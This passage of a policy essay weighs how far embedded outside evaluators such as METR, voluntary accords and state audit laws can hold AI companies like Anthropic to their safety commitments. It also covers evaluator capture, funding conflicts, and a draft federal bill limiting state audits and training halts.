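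Anthropic has begun to try this. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators on the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

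Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, which is what *k* measures. They address step 2, since the public no longer has to rely only on the company's own account. But the evaluators can't stop a release, so they can raise *k* only if a bad report would embarrass the company into changing course or prompt an official to act.

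There is some evidence that outside review changes what companies write. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of automated research, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version as its revised review anticipated. It is harder to say whether a review would change what a company does with a model worth billions of dollars.

The November report on the speed of Anthropic's research also shows the limits of publication. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. The second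 reason is a good one for keeping the details from rivals, but it doesn't explain why an official with a security clearance shouldn't see them.

Evaluators can be corrupted too, and working inside a company probably makes this more likely. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, which METR doesn't have. Even so, an internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2009 that its examiners were too deferential to the banks. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs and later dismissed, released secret recordings. She said they showed colleagues going easy on the bank, which the New York Fed denied.

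The six people from METR will eat with Anthropic's staff and may come to like them. METR's other researchers can't see their work, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. That protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer colleagues who can tell the six if they are becoming less impartial. METR could address step 1 by replacing the six every year or so. It would lose some expertise each time, but a newcomer is more likely to be surprised by something everyone else has got used to.

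Evaluators' financial ties to the AI industry are a harder problem. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture makes some of its money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them, and Reuters reported that both had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. Auditors who want to be rehired tend to adopt their client's view. Funding evaluations through a levy on all frontier AI companies, and having a public body assign the evaluators, would remove much of that pressure. Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding this work, so governments could still create one.

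### Audit laws and the White House accord

Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave. The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar weakness because it is voluntary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If they do, the accord helps with step 2. But it is one more commitment that executives may later abandon, so its value depends on the same *k*. It could still be useful, because a company that drops a public promise made alongside five competitors will have to explain why.

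Illinois's audit law is a better answer to step 2, because a legal duty doesn't lapse when a company changes its mind. A law can't make an auditor perceptive or brave, so it does less about step 1 unless it also controls who chooses and pays the auditor. But companies can try to change the law. Wiblin reports that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have barred states from requiring independent evaluations, published safety plans or incident reports. He thinks it would have undone most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part of the bill.

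Under the same draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent. The order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin, who campaigns for tougher treatment of AI companies, thought this made training far too hard to halt. He also understood why Anthropic might want these limits, since hostile officials could use a broad power to extract political favours from the company while ignoring real dangers.

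That worry is reasonable, and it applies the argument from corruption to officials. But making the power nearly unusable is a poor response, because it leaves the company to judge its own case. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general take cases to the court too. If the Commerce Secretary were too friendly with a company to act, an attorney general in California or Illinois could. An attorney general who acted out of spite or ambition would still have to convince a judge. This addresses step 2 for both officials and companies, since no one person's judgment would decide whether a dangerous training run goes ahead.
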